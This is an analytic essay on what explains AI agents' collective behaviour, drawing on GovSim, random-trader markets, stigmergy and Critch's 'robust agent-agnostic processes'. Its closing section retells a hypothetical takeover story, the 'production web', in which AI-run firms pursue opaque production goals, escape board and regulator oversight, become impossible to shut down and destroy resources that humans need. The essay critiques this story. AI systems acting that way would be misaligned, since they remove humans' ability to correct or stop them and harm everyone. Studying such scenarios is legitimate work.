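# What explains the collective behaviour of AI agents: their shared environment, their goals or the group itself

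## What it means to explain what a population of agents does

An AI agent is an AI system that observes its situation and chooses actions over many steps. Most agents today combine a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and reason in words) with tools and a memory of what the agent has done. People have begun to let agents shop, search and post on social media for them, so agents increasingly act in the same places as other agents. A population's aggregate behaviour is the overall pattern its agents' actions produce, such as a price, a convention or the collapse of a resource.

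A population of agents often behaves in ways that nobody intended. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how programs gathering training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting websites. Their combined requests knocked some of the sites offline, much as a deliberate attack would have. One could attribute the outages to the sites, which served all comers without an effective limit, to the programs, which took as much as they could get, or to the competition as a whole, which no single program created. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what belongs to the agents, what belongs to their surroundings, and what it takes for either to explain anything.

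An agent's disposition is what it tends to do in given circumstances, including any goals it pursues. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured one disposition directly. They told a language model how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and asked whether it would share the post too, repeating the question 200 times for each combination of numbers. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared the post, the model shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the same fraction, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Two agents with the same disposition can therefore behave differently because their circumstances differ.

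The shared environment is everything outside an agent that it has in common with the others: resources, rules, rewards, channels of communication and the traces that other agents leave. In some experiments, the computer code contains parts of both the agents and their environment. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes seven agents competing for a limited capacity. Each agent has a number between 0 and 1, called its disposition, which sets how far it follows or goes against its language model's forecast of demand. The capacity is stored in code outside the agents, and they do not know its value.

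Outside such experiments, it is harder to separate the agents from their environment because, as *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out, each agent in a shared world is part of every other agent's environment. A workable convention is to treat every agent's disposition as belonging to the agents, and to count as environment only what their actions leave behind, such as a message on a board or a smaller stock of fish.

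### Five agents and a lake

The simplest full example is the fishing version of GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built in *Cooperate or Collapse*, in which language-model agents live off a common resource. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, the simulation carries out the catches simultaneously and makes them public, and the agents talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the limit of 100 tons. If it falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this set-up with groups of three and five, keeping the model constant while varying the relations between the agents.

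Suppose, for simplicity, that each agent takes the same amount every month. If each takes 12, the group takes 60 of the initial 100. That leaves 40, which doubles to 80. In the second month the group takes another 60, leaving 20, which doubles to 40. In the third month the agents take all of it. If each takes 10 instead, the group takes 50 and the remaining 50 doubles back to 100, so the lake's stock lasts indefinitely.

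The stock can replace a total monthly catch of *H* only if it stands at 2*H* or more, and any shortfall below that level doubles every month. A catch of 60 tons needs a stock of 120, so with 100 tons in the lake the shortfall starts at 20 and grows to 40 and then 80. If four agents take 10 tons each and one takes 11, the group needs a stock of 102 tons and has 100. The stock then falls from 100 to 98, 94, 86, 70, 38 and 0, so one extra ton a month empties the lake in six months.

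There are two obvious ways to save it. The simulation could enforce a quota by blocking any catch above 10 tons per agent, or someone could replace the agents with others that choose to take 10 tons without being told to.

| What each agent would take if free to | No quota | Quota of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tons | 100, 80, 40, 0 | stays at 100 |
| 10 tons | stays at 100 | stays at 100 |

### Causes as things that make a difference

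According to the philosopher James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one thing causes another, roughly, if changing the first in the right way would change the second. The phrase "in the right way" is needed because of cases like the barometer. Air pressure drives both the barometer's reading and the storm, so the reading changes when a storm is coming, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring one.

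Woodward calls the right kind of change an intervention. An intervention on *X*, meant to test whether *X* affects *Y*, must meet four conditions. It alone sets the value of *X*, cutting *X* off from its usual causes. It can affect *Y* only through *X*. It does not come from something that affects *Y* by another route. And it leaves the other causes of *Y* as they were. A drug trial without a placebo breaks the second condition, because handing a patient a pill may help even when the drug does nothing.

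Experiments on language-model agents can have the same problem. An experimenter who announces a quota in the agents' instructions changes the rule, but may also change how much the agents would take if left alone. If the lake then survives, the experimenter can't tell which change was responsible. Enforcing the quota in the code and leaving the instructions untouched comes closer to changing only the rule.

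If the interventions are clean, the table can be read as a set of causal claims. Adding the quota prevents collapse if the agents would otherwise take 12 and changes nothing if they would take 10. Likewise, replacing greedy agents with restrained ones saves a lake without a quota but makes no difference to a lake that has one. The rule and the agents' dispositions are therefore both causes of the outcome, and the effect of each depends on the other. Lauren Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, compares social structure and individual choice to the battery and switch of a flashlight, which gives light only when the battery is in and the switch is on. The comparison fits this case well, since the lake collapses only when there is no quota and the agents overfish.

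The lake's survival is harder to explain. In the bottom right cell of the table, the lake has both a quota and restrained agents. It survives without the quota, and it also survives if the quota stays but greedy agents replace the restrained ones. An investigator who tested one factor at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how geneticists handle the same difficulty when one group of genes stands in for another. They switch off the backup before varying the gene they are interested in. For the lake, that means lifting the quota and then exchanging the agents. A population may behave well for two reasons at once, and only combined interventions will reveal this.

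The timing of an intervention also matters. A quota of 10 saves the lake if it starts when the lake is full, but not if it starts a month later, after greedy agents have reduced the stock to 80 tons. In that case the group takes 50 tons and leaves 30, which doubles to 60. It then takes 50 again and leaves 10, which doubles to 20, and the next catch empties the lake. The largest safe catch is always half the present stock, so at 80 tons the quota would have to be 8.

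### Why this and not that

If both the rule and the dispositions are causes of the collapse, which one explains it depends on the question being asked. The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that people who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened *rather than* something else, and that the alternative they have in mind determines which cause answers their question. If India has a famine during a drought, the drought explains why the famine happened this year and not in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it happened in India and not in other countries. On Lipton's account, a good answer cites a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the case it is compared with, so a drought that struck two countries cannot explain why only one of them had a famine.

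The explanation for the lake's collapse also depends on which lake it is compared with. The next lake had the same kind of agents but did not collapse, because it had a quota. A third lake had no quota and did not collapse either, because its agents took 10 tons each instead of 12. In a lake where the fish triple each month, five agents taking 12 tons each do no harm, so compared with that lake, the collapse is explained by slow regrowth and not by the rule or the agents.

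Much of the disagreement about what drives a population of agents probably arises because researchers vary different things. Those who vary the rules and keep the model fixed will find that the rules explain the differences in behaviour, while those who compare models under the same rules will find that the models' dispositions do. These findings are compatible because the researchers asked different questions.

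Still, we can't choose the contrast freely. Sally Haslanger's *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (2015) discusses an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. The better explanation is that she wrote the *best* exam in a class with only one A to give. Saying that she wrote a thoughtful and original exam is a worse explanation because it suggests that anyone who did the same would also have got an A. The same problem arises if the whole lake has a cap of 50 tons and the agents divide it as they can. An agent's persistence may explain why it got 20 tons and its neighbour got 5. But all five agents could not have got 20 tons by persisting, and persistence doesn't explain why the group took 50 tons rather than 60.

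Haslanger also argues that the structural explanation is often preferable because it tends to be more stable, meaning that it would still hold if the details had been different. With a quota of 10 tons in force from the start, the lake survives whether the agents would otherwise have taken 10, 12 or 40. Restraint without a quota is more fragile, as the single agent taking 11 tons showed. But stability depends on what varies, and if conditions change rather than the agents, a flexible disposition is the more stable explanation. If the fish increased by half each month instead of doubling, agents taking their full 10 tons under the old quota would run the lake down from 100 tons to 75, then 37.5, then nothing. Agents disposed to work out what the lake can replace, and to take a fifth of that each, would cut back to about 6.7 tons and keep the lake full.

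Ross offers another reason to give structure more weight. A rule or a shortage sets the range of options from which individuals choose. It also usually changes more slowly than a decision, and the people it constrains do not shape it in return over the period in question. Populations of AI agents may not clearly meet that last condition. The agents in GovSim talk every month, and Piatti and colleagues classified 62% of what the agents wrote to each other as negotiation. If five agents agree in March to take no more than 10 tons each, that limit is part of their environment in April, but over the whole year it is a product of their dispositions.

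### Environment or agents, group or individual

The question so far has been whether the shared environment or the agents' dispositions explain an aggregate outcome. People easily confuse this with the question of whether an explanation that cites properties of the whole group can stand on its own or is only shorthand for a longer explanation about individuals. "The environment did it" and "the group did it" are different claims, but they sound alike because both take the credit or blame away from the individual agent.

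Suppose each agent earns one coin per ton of fish and is fined three coins for each ton above 10. An agent that tries to end up with the most coins will take exactly 10, and the lake will last. The fine, a feature of the environment, explains this result, because any other coin-maximising agent would do the same. Yet the explanation depends entirely on individual choices, since each of the five agents separately calculates that 10 is best, and it involves no property of the group. Debra Satz and John Ferejohn made a related point about economics in 1994. *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi, 2016) summarises it as follows. Philosophers usually take rational-choice explanations to be about individual psychology, but where constraints are strong, the explanatory power lies in the environment, and the theorist only attributes interests to whoever occupies a given position.

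An explanation can also cite individual dispositions and still be about the group. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has threshold 0, one has threshold 1, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. In general, the number of people rioting at the next step equals the number whose thresholds are no higher than the number rioting now, so a single gap among the low thresholds can stop the riot from spreading.

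The square is the same in both cases, and the average threshold has moved only from 49.5 to 49.51. The difference is the gap, which is a feature of the whole distribution and not of any one person. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes. A newspaper would report a crowd of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. An individualist can reply that the distribution is just a list of 100 thresholds, and that the list already contains the gap. The dispute about levels can fairly be stated as whether naming the gap explains something that the list does not.

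Populations of AI agents can resemble human populations at the group level without resembling them at the individual level. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language-model agents with people in repeated games on networks, where players cooperate by giving something up to help others. Overall, cooperation developed much as it did among people, but the individual agents varied less than people did and followed different rules for when to return cooperation. The lake example shows how this can happen, since a total catch of 50 may come from five agents taking 10 each or from one taking 30 and four taking 5 each. The total cannot change unless somebody's catch does, but many different sets of catches add up to the same total.

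According to the environment-first view, resources, rules and rewards are the main explanation, so most agents placed in the same setting would produce much the same pattern. A closely related view is that the process matters most, because some sequences of events tend to run their course whichever agents carry out the steps. According to the agent-first view, the agents' dispositions are the main explanation, and a setting that ruins one population may leave another unharmed. A further view is that some groups are themselves agents that form aims and adapt their actions to them, and so have their own dispositions.

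On the question of levels, individualists hold that a group-level explanation adds nothing once every agent, its circumstances and its dealings with the others have been described. Their opponents hold that a group-level explanation can be complete and good, and need not be replaced by one about individuals. Either position can be combined with most views about whether the environment, the agents' goals or the group comes first. For example, someone who explains the lake's survival by the fine, and the fine's effect by five separate calculations, is an individualist who puts the environment first.

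## The view that the shared environment explains the outcome

The environment-first view is much older than today's AI agents. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave its best-known illustration in "The Psychology of Thinking", a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial*. An ant walks home across a beach, climbing slopes at an angle and going around pebbles. When drawn, its path looks irregular and hard to describe. Simon argued that this complexity comes from the beach, not from the ant, which has only a general sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it reaches it. Another small creature with the same home, or a machine of the same size with a few simple rules for slopes and obstacles, might well take a very similar path.

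The words "with the same home" matter because a creature that lived elsewhere would cross the same beach by a different route. The beach therefore explains the bends in the path but not its destination. The path also depends on the ant's limited foresight. Simon noted that it is easy to trap an ant in a deep detour, which an animal with better eyesight might avoid.

Simon then applied the hypothesis to human thinking, but to do so he counted most of what a person remembers as part of the environment that the person adapts to. Doing the same for AI agents would count much of what distinguishes one agent from another as part of the environment. Under the definitions used here, an agent's private memory belongs to the agent, and only a memory that several agents use counts as shared environment. An explanation of AI agents' behaviour that starts from the environment can therefore include less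 under that heading than Simon's did.

Simon's example of the ant also involves only one agent. In a population, the environment can shape the outcome by limiting what agents can do, by rewarding or preserving some kinds of behaviour, or by holding traces that guide later agents.

### Constraint: traders who bid at random

The best-known evidence that constraints can explain most of the outcome comes from a course on computer trading that the economist Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. The students traded in a double auction, the kind of market that most stock exchanges run. Buyers can make bids and sellers asks at any time, only the highest bid and the lowest ask stand, and a trade happens when the two meet or cross.

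In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) describes putting three different sets of traders into the same market of six buyers and six sellers. Each seller knew what its own units would cost to supply, each buyer knew what a unit was worth to it, and nobody knew anyone else's figures. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, where supply meets demand. Students trading by hand quickly reached prices in the low eighties. Sunder then asked them to write programs to trade for them. The programs had little in common with one another or with how the students had traded by hand, but prices again settled between $82 and $86, though they fluctuated more.

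Finally, Sunder and his colleague Dhananjay Gode filled the market with 12 copies of a one-line program. As a seller, it asked a random price between its cost and $200. As a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and what the unit was worth to it. It had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to maximise anything. Prices fluctuated still more, but they approached the predicted range, and the traders as a group obtained about 99% of the possible gains, almost the same share as the students. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and found none.

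A small example in Tubaro's *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (2009) helps show how random bids can do so well. In it, five buyers each want one unit and five sellers each have one to sell.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a unit is worth to each buyer | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| What a unit costs each seller | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only determines how they share it. The largest possible total gain is 15, which requires the three buyers with the highest values to buy from the three sellers with the lowest costs. If everyone trades, the total is 30 minus 25, or 5, however the traders pair up. No one has to make a loss for this to happen, because the buyer at 10 can buy from the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 from the seller at 7, and so on, with a gain of 1 each time. Preventing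 losses is therefore not enough to make the market efficient.

The auction's rules impose an order on random bids and offers. A buyer who bids at random up to their value bids 5 on average if that value is 10, and 1 if it is 2. Only the highest bid stands, so buyers with high values tend to trade first. Sellers with low costs also tend to trade early, because only the lowest offer stands. Traders whose offers aren't accepted can try again. As the high-value buyers and low-cost sellers leave, the range of prices at which the others could still agree narrows, which also tends to bring the last trades close to the equilibrium price.

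In 1993, Gode and Sunder published a comparison of business students with two kinds of random trader, under five different arrangements of supply and demand. Both kinds of random trader drew their bids and asks from the whole numbers 1 to 200, but one kind could not bid above its value or ask below its cost. According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, the students and the constrained traders both achieved close to 99% of the possible gains. The unconstrained traders achieved about 90% or less, and their prices never settled. In Tubaro's market, an unconstrained buyer might buy a unit worth 2 to it from the seller whose cost is 9, which would reduce the total gains by 7.

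Random traders also reproduce effects that economists had attributed to strategy. In theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price has no effect, but it does have effects in experiments with people, and researchers had supposed that people bargain differently when there is a ceiling. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder found five of the seven known effects of such price controls in markets of random traders, which cannot change how they bargain. He treats random traders as a baseline. If they reproduce an effect, the market mechanism can produce it without any strategy, and only the remaining effects have to come from what traders are trying to do.

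In many markets, that remainder includes the price. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price among random traders can be well away from equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) explains that supply and demand in all five of Gode and Sunder's markets happened to make the expected price equal the equilibrium price, and that prices fail to converge on equilibrium when one or both curves are flat. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) notes that Cliff and Bruten still agreed that the market mechanism plays a major role in achieving high efficiency.

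Suppose that the supply and demand curves are flat, with ten sellers who each have a cost of 50 and five buyers who each value a unit at 100. There are more units than buyers, so competition should push the price down to about 50. But random sellers ask anything from 50 to 200 and random buyers bid anything up to 100, so trades take place at prices scattered between 50 and 100. The range does not narrow as trading goes on, because all the remaining buyers have the same value and all the remaining sellers have the same cost. Every trade still gains 50, so five trades achieve the maximum total gain of 250. The auction and the limit on bids and asks account for that total, but a price near 50 requires sellers who are inclined to undercut one another.

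Cliff and Bruten therefore gave their traders a simple way to learn. Each trader adjusts its profit margin after every bid, ask or trade it observes. These traders' prices were closer to those of human traders, and their individual profits were much closer to what theory predicts, in some cases by a factor of about ten. How the gains are divided among traders seems to depend on the traders far more than the total gain does.

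Later researchers have challenged parts of Cliff and Bruten's argument. *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012) cites one analysis that found its mathematical foundation incorrect and another that favoured Gode and Sunder. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as convergence. Gode and Sunder pointed to prices near the end of each trading period, but Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, measured how much prices varied within a period. The typical standard deviation was 8.53 for constrained random traders, 1.70 for people and 1.74 for programs with a simple form of learning. The random traders' prices also started swinging again at the start of each period, so they never settled as people's prices do.

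Gjerstad and Shachat's more serious objection is that the constraint, a refusal to trade at a loss, belongs to the traders rather than the market. An exchange can stop buyers from bidding more money than they have. But it has no reason to stop them from bidding more than the good is worth to them, and to do so it would have to ask them what the good is worth to them, search them for extra cash and confiscate it. If they are right, replacing unconstrained traders with constrained ones changed the agents, not the rules. Tubaro similarly concludes that the constrained traders have more than zero intelligence because they accept only trades that leave them better off. Sunder himself now describes them as having the judgment to avoid losses.

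This objection seems right. The experiment shows that one very weak disposition, avoiding losses, is enough for high efficiency in this kind of auction, and that the large differences between a random number generator and a business student add almost nothing to that efficiency. It doesn't show that the market makes dispositions irrelevant. For software agents, the same limit can also belong to either the disposition or the environment. A company that tells its purchasing agent never to pay more than $80 is relying on the agent's disposition, but if the payment system rejects anything above $80, the limit is part of the environment.

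Even among traders that avoid losses, intelligence may matter under one set of rules and not under another. Gode and Sunder's traders could keep drawing new random prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this assumption and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for efficiency. Learning then improves efficiency sharply, although it slightly reduces efficiency when traders can redraw. The double auction does better than the other sequential trading arrangements in both cases. The rules therefore affect the outcome partly by determining how much the agents' abilities matter.

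Models of random traders have had mixed success outside the laboratory. Ladley describes a model of random orders that explains 96% of the variance in the gap between the best bid and the best ask on the London Stock Exchange, and 76% of the variance in how far prices move. The model leaves out strategy, but it still contains a good deal of information about what traders do, because the modellers estimated its key parameters, including how often traders place and cancel orders, from the exchange's own data. But Brandouy, Corelli and colleagues (2012) find in *A re-examination of the “zero is enough” hypothesis* that random traders can generate the general patterns of financial markets but have no quantitative predictive power.

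### Incentives and selection

Gode and Sunder built on an older argument by the economist Gary Becker, who showed in 1962 that demand falls as prices rise even if consumers choose at random. Suppose that people with $100 each divide it at random between bread and milk. On average they spend $50 on bread, which buys 50 loaves at $1 each or 25 at $2. They buy less bread at the higher price because the same money buys fewer loaves, even though nobody has decided to cut back.

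A limit on what people can afford affects everyone, whatever they want. Most settings leave people more choice than that, and shape behaviour by rewarding some choices more than others. Satz and Ferejohn conclude that rational-choice theory works best where strong constraints leave people the least choice, which is why economists are better at explaining firms in competitive markets than at explaining consumers. A firm that charges more than its rivals loses customers, and one with higher costs loses money. Whether the owner wants wealth, prestige or a quiet life, the firm has to keep its costs down to survive, so an economist can predict a good deal about it without knowing anything about the owner. A consumer choosing between tea and coffee is under no such pressure, so an economist has to know which one that person prefers to predict the choice.

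Protevi calls this an externalist interpretation of rational choice, and notes that Satz and Ferejohn recommend it only in some contexts. That restriction is important for AI agents, because a shopping agent with a fixed budget, a list and a deadline is in much the same position as the firm, while one told to find its user something nice is closer to the consumer.

Competition can produce the same behaviour through incentives or through selection. Owners may cut costs because they see that they will otherwise go bankrupt, which is an effect of incentives. Or they may pay no attention and go bankrupt, so that selection leaves the market to firms whose costs happened to be low. Incentives only work on agents that care about the reward. A fine of three coins per ton of fish restrains agents that want coins, but agents indifferent to coins will ignore it and empty the lake. Selection can work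 even if agents want nothing, as long as they vary and the setting lets some kinds last longer or leave more copies.

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a simulation that shows selection working on its own. A simulated body moves around a dish containing food, steered by a very simple controller with no goal or reward. Each controller lasts for a limited time, measured by a clock that runs twenty times more slowly near the food, and has no information about how long it has left. When its time is up, a slightly altered copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller takes over the body. In a version where the food could move, the share of time the population spent near the food rose from about 3% at the start to between 68% and 86% by the end of the runs.

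Other versions of the simulation show the limits of explaining behaviour by the setting. In one, selection settled on a constant backward push that held the body near the food without using any sensors. The setting favoured this behaviour because it worked and was easy to reach from the starting population, but a steering program that Shkolnikov wrote by hand did better. In another version, Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food sensors halfway through. The population acquired a new way of steering where selection continued, but a controller that he had frozen kept using the old one and steered away from the food. An environment can explain behaviour through selection only if turnover continues for long enough, and until then agents behave in ways that suit their previous environment.

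Someone who puts the agents first can also point out that selection works by changing which dispositions are present. At any moment, the controller's wiring determines which way the body turns. The wiring explains why the body turned left just now, while the food explains why controllers wired that way are the ones still running.

### Positions and the people who fill them

Philosophers have generalised the point about firms into accounts of structural explanation, which explain an outcome by the position a person or agent is in. In an example from Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981), a fox eats a rabbit. One explanation is that the rabbit passed close to that fox at that moment, and another is that there were a great many foxes. The second better explains why the rabbit was eaten at all, because a rabbit that had avoided this fox would probably have met another. The first explains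 only why this fox ate it and when. The small websites that went offline under competing download programs may have been in the rabbit's position, because if one program had held back, the rest could still have overloaded the site.

In this example, the foxes are part of the rabbit's environment, but their number is also a property of the foxes as a group. A structural explanation can therefore count in favour of either the environment or the group level, depending on whose behaviour is being explained.

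Haslanger discusses a couple, Larry and Lisa, who have a baby and cannot afford childcare. Larry earns more, as men on average do, so they decide that Lisa will leave her job. The decision is their own, but the wage gap and the price of childcare make it reasonable, and couples with different characters would often decide the same thing in their place. When many couples do so, employers come to expect women to leave, which helps maintain the wage gap, so the structure that explains each couple's choice partly consists of the results of other couples' choices.

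That loop makes it hard to meet Ross's condition that people do not shape the structure in return. The rules of a double auction meet the condition for an afternoon's trading. The wage gap meets it for Larry and Lisa, because their one decision hardly affects the gap, but not for a whole generation of couples. For agents that work by leaving things for one another to find, the condition fails almost from the start.

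### Traces: ants on a bridge and agents in a file system

Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment that prompt others to act. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to describe how termites build. One termite's work prompts another to add to it, so the termites build the nest without a plan or direct communication.

In 1990, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues studied a simple case by attaching a bridge with two equally long branches to a nest of Argentine ants. These ants lay down a scented chemical as they walk and tend to go where it is stronger. At first they used both branches about equally. Then one branch happened to get a few more ants, their scent attracted others, and that branch soon carried most of the traffic. Which branch won varied between trials.

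The researchers described the ants' choices with a formula. If *A* ants have already taken the first branch and *B* the second, the probability that the next ant takes the first is

P(A) = (k + A)^n / ((k + A)^n + (k + B)^n)

The number *k* represents how attractive a branch is without any scent, so a large *k* means early traffic makes little difference. The number *n* represents how sharply ants respond to a difference in scent. Values of about 20 for *k* and 2 for *n* fit the ants well. If 30 ants have taken the first branch and 10 the second, adding 20 to each count and squaring gives 2,500 and 900. The next ant takes the first branch with probability 2,500/3,400, or about 0.74.

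At that point the leading branch has had 75% of the traffic, so a 0.74 chance of being chosen is not quite enough to increase its share. With more ants, the chance is high enough. The table keeps the three-to-one split and changes only the number of ants.

| Ants so far on each branch | Leading branch's share so far | Chance for the next ant, n = 2 | Chance for the next ant, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
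| 30 and 10 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 60 and 20 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 300 and 100 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

When *n* is 2, the next ant's chance of taking the leading branch exceeds that branch's share of the traffic so far once *A* times *B* is greater than *k* squared, which here is 400. When *n* is 1, that chance is always lower than the branch's share, and the traffic usually ends up fairly evenly divided. The scent is on the bridge in both cases, but whether it leads to a single crowded branch depends on how sharply the ants respond to it, which is a disposition.

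The environment explains some things that the dispositions can't. Identical ants on identical bridges end up on different branches only because the early traffic in each colony happened to leave its scent in different places. In a related experiment by Goss and colleagues in 1989, the branches had different lengths, and most ants came to use the shorter one, largely because ants that took it got back sooner and reinforced its trail earlier. But when the short branch was added only after a trail had formed on the long one, the ants mostly kept to the long one. This difference comes from the order in which the branches were available and the trail that resulted, not from the ants or the finished bridge.

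For AI agents, shared files, databases and code can play the same part as the scent. Shkolnikov describes how one agent changes the shared environment and another responds to the result, without any message passing between them. Suppose that several coding agents work on the same program, and one writes a function for converting dates that mishandles leap years. The next agent finds the function and uses it. The more places it appears in, the more it looks like the normal way to handle dates in that program, and the more likely later agents are to use it too. The company could replace every agent overnight with a different model, and the new ones would start work among the same files. (A message board that agents can read and write to is another such environment, and one figures in the later case of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.)

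Language models can respond to both the amount of earlier activity and its proportions, as the model in Baumann and Starnini's test did. This resembles the ants' rule, in which a three-to-one split has a stronger effect as traffic grows.

Two differences make it harder to predict behaviour from the traces AI agents leave than from scent. A file stays until someone deletes it, so an early mistake can last much longer than it would in scent, which fades. A file can also contain a plan, an argument or an instruction, which different models may interpret differently, whereas scent varies mainly in strength. One agent may copy the faulty date function because it is already everywhere, and another may test it first and repair it. The existing code explains the outcome well for the first agent, but a population with enough agents like the second would remove the mistake, and the trace would then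 explain very little of the outcome.

### Which other agents might have been there

An explanation based on the shared environment may appeal to constraints, incentives, selection or traces. In each case, it holds only if the outcome would have been much the same with any other agents that might plausibly have been there. Andrew Critch calls a sequence of events that meets this condition a robust agent-agnostic process.

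Most of the difficulty lies in deciding which agents "plausibly" covers. If it covered every conceivable agent, hardly any explanation would pass, since the auction wastes gains from trade when traders ignore losses, and ants that cannot smell cannot follow a scent trail. Almost any explanation would pass if the word covered only the agents actually present. Twelve copies of one program may reach the same price every time because of the market or because of the program, and we cannot find out which by running the same twelve copies again.

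Sometimes the environment narrows the range. Traders who keep buying at a loss run out of money, so in a market that has been open for years it is reasonable to assume that most remaining traders avoid losses. That assumption is less reasonable in a market that opened last week to untested agents. The range can also change as developers improve their agents. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error for a reward, and found strategies that did better in a market of zero-intelligence traders. A company that wants its agent to make money therefore has a reason not to send a random one, and the results for random traders and business students may not hold for a market full of agents trained to exploit it.

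An environment can also make an outcome resilient without having produced it. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, distinguishes explaining why a pattern emerged or continued from explaining why it is resilient. In the lake with both a quota and restrained agents, the quota has never blocked a catch. It therefore explains why the lake would survive even if the agents became less restrained, but not how much they took this year.

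## The view that the process matters more than who carries it out

Critch, an AI researcher, developed the idea of a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, to explain disasters that no single person, company or AI system causes. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes several hypothetical ways such a process could lead to human extinction through AI. He argues that correcting or shutting down a particular system would not be enough to stop the process, because other agents would carry out the same steps.

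His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because when one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the way and the rest follow, and it matters little who is at the front at any moment.

A process can have one of these properties without the other. When people pass buckets of water along a line to a fire, they can stand in any order, but the water stops if one of them leaves. A guided tour can carry on if a tourist leaves, but not if the guide does.

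Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. He suspects that some dangerous processes involving AI are similar, and that changing the structure of society might be easier than changing one company or system at a time.

However, the walkers can swap places only because they all want to have dinner together. If strangers with other plans replaced half of them, the group would break up. A process may therefore continue however the same agents are arranged, but not if they are replaced by agents with different dispositions.

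### The production web

Critch's main example is a story he calls the production web. Technology companies sell AI tools that recommend more profitable business decisions, and managers find that the tools can run their staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the tools spread through nearly every industry. The most automated companies make deals faster and increasingly trade with one another. Eventually, companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can supply each other with everything they need, and software and robots replace almost all their remaining workers.

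At first, people benefit from plentiful, very cheap goods. But the companies now pursue whatever goals their training happened to produce, which amount roughly to maximising production, and neither their boards nor regulators can understand what they are doing. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

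Critch retells the story with different agents taking different steps.

| Version | Automated first | Automated later | How payments keep up with faster trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Management | Engineering | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies |
| Engineering first | Engineering | Management | Companies abandon banks for digital currencies |
| Banks adapt | Management | Engineering | Some banks automate themselves |

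In the last version, regulators adapt too and demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then use looser rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose importance. In every version, competition to produce more increases automation and reduces human control, and people eventually die out.

Critch wrote the same ending into all three of these illustrative stories, so their agreement is not evidence that real economies would end the same way. One reviewer who admires the essay objects that it assumes too much efficiency, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against automation.

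### Competition as a control loop

Critch argues that a process that keeps going despite disturbances probably contains a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on when a room gets too cold. In the production web, competition makes the corrections. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to faster rivals, so it either automates or shrinks. Similarly, a slow bank loses customers and a strict country loses companies. Competition acts on a different agent in each case, but it always moves the economy back towards more automation.

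Some processes survive a disturbance without any such loop. When five agents each take 12 tons of fish a month, the lake runs out of fish in the third month. If one agent takes only 10, the stock goes from 100 tons to 84, 52 and 0, so the fish still run out in the third month. Nothing corrected the change, which was too small to delay this.

If two agents cut their catch to 7 tons each, the total falls from 60 tons to 50 and the lake survives. If the other three respond by taking the 10 tons that those two gave up, the total returns to 60 and the lake empties when it would have without the cuts. This lake has a control loop, in which the other agents' response cancels out the two agents' restraint.

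A loop must also work quickly enough to matter. Suppose that automated companies start with a tenth of an economy's output and grow by 10% a year, while the other companies grow by 5%. The automated companies will produce half of the output after about 47 years. If the others grow by 9%, this will take about 240 years, which leaves plenty of time for governments to act or for the advantage to disappear. The production web therefore depends on automation bringing a large advantage or governments responding very slowly.

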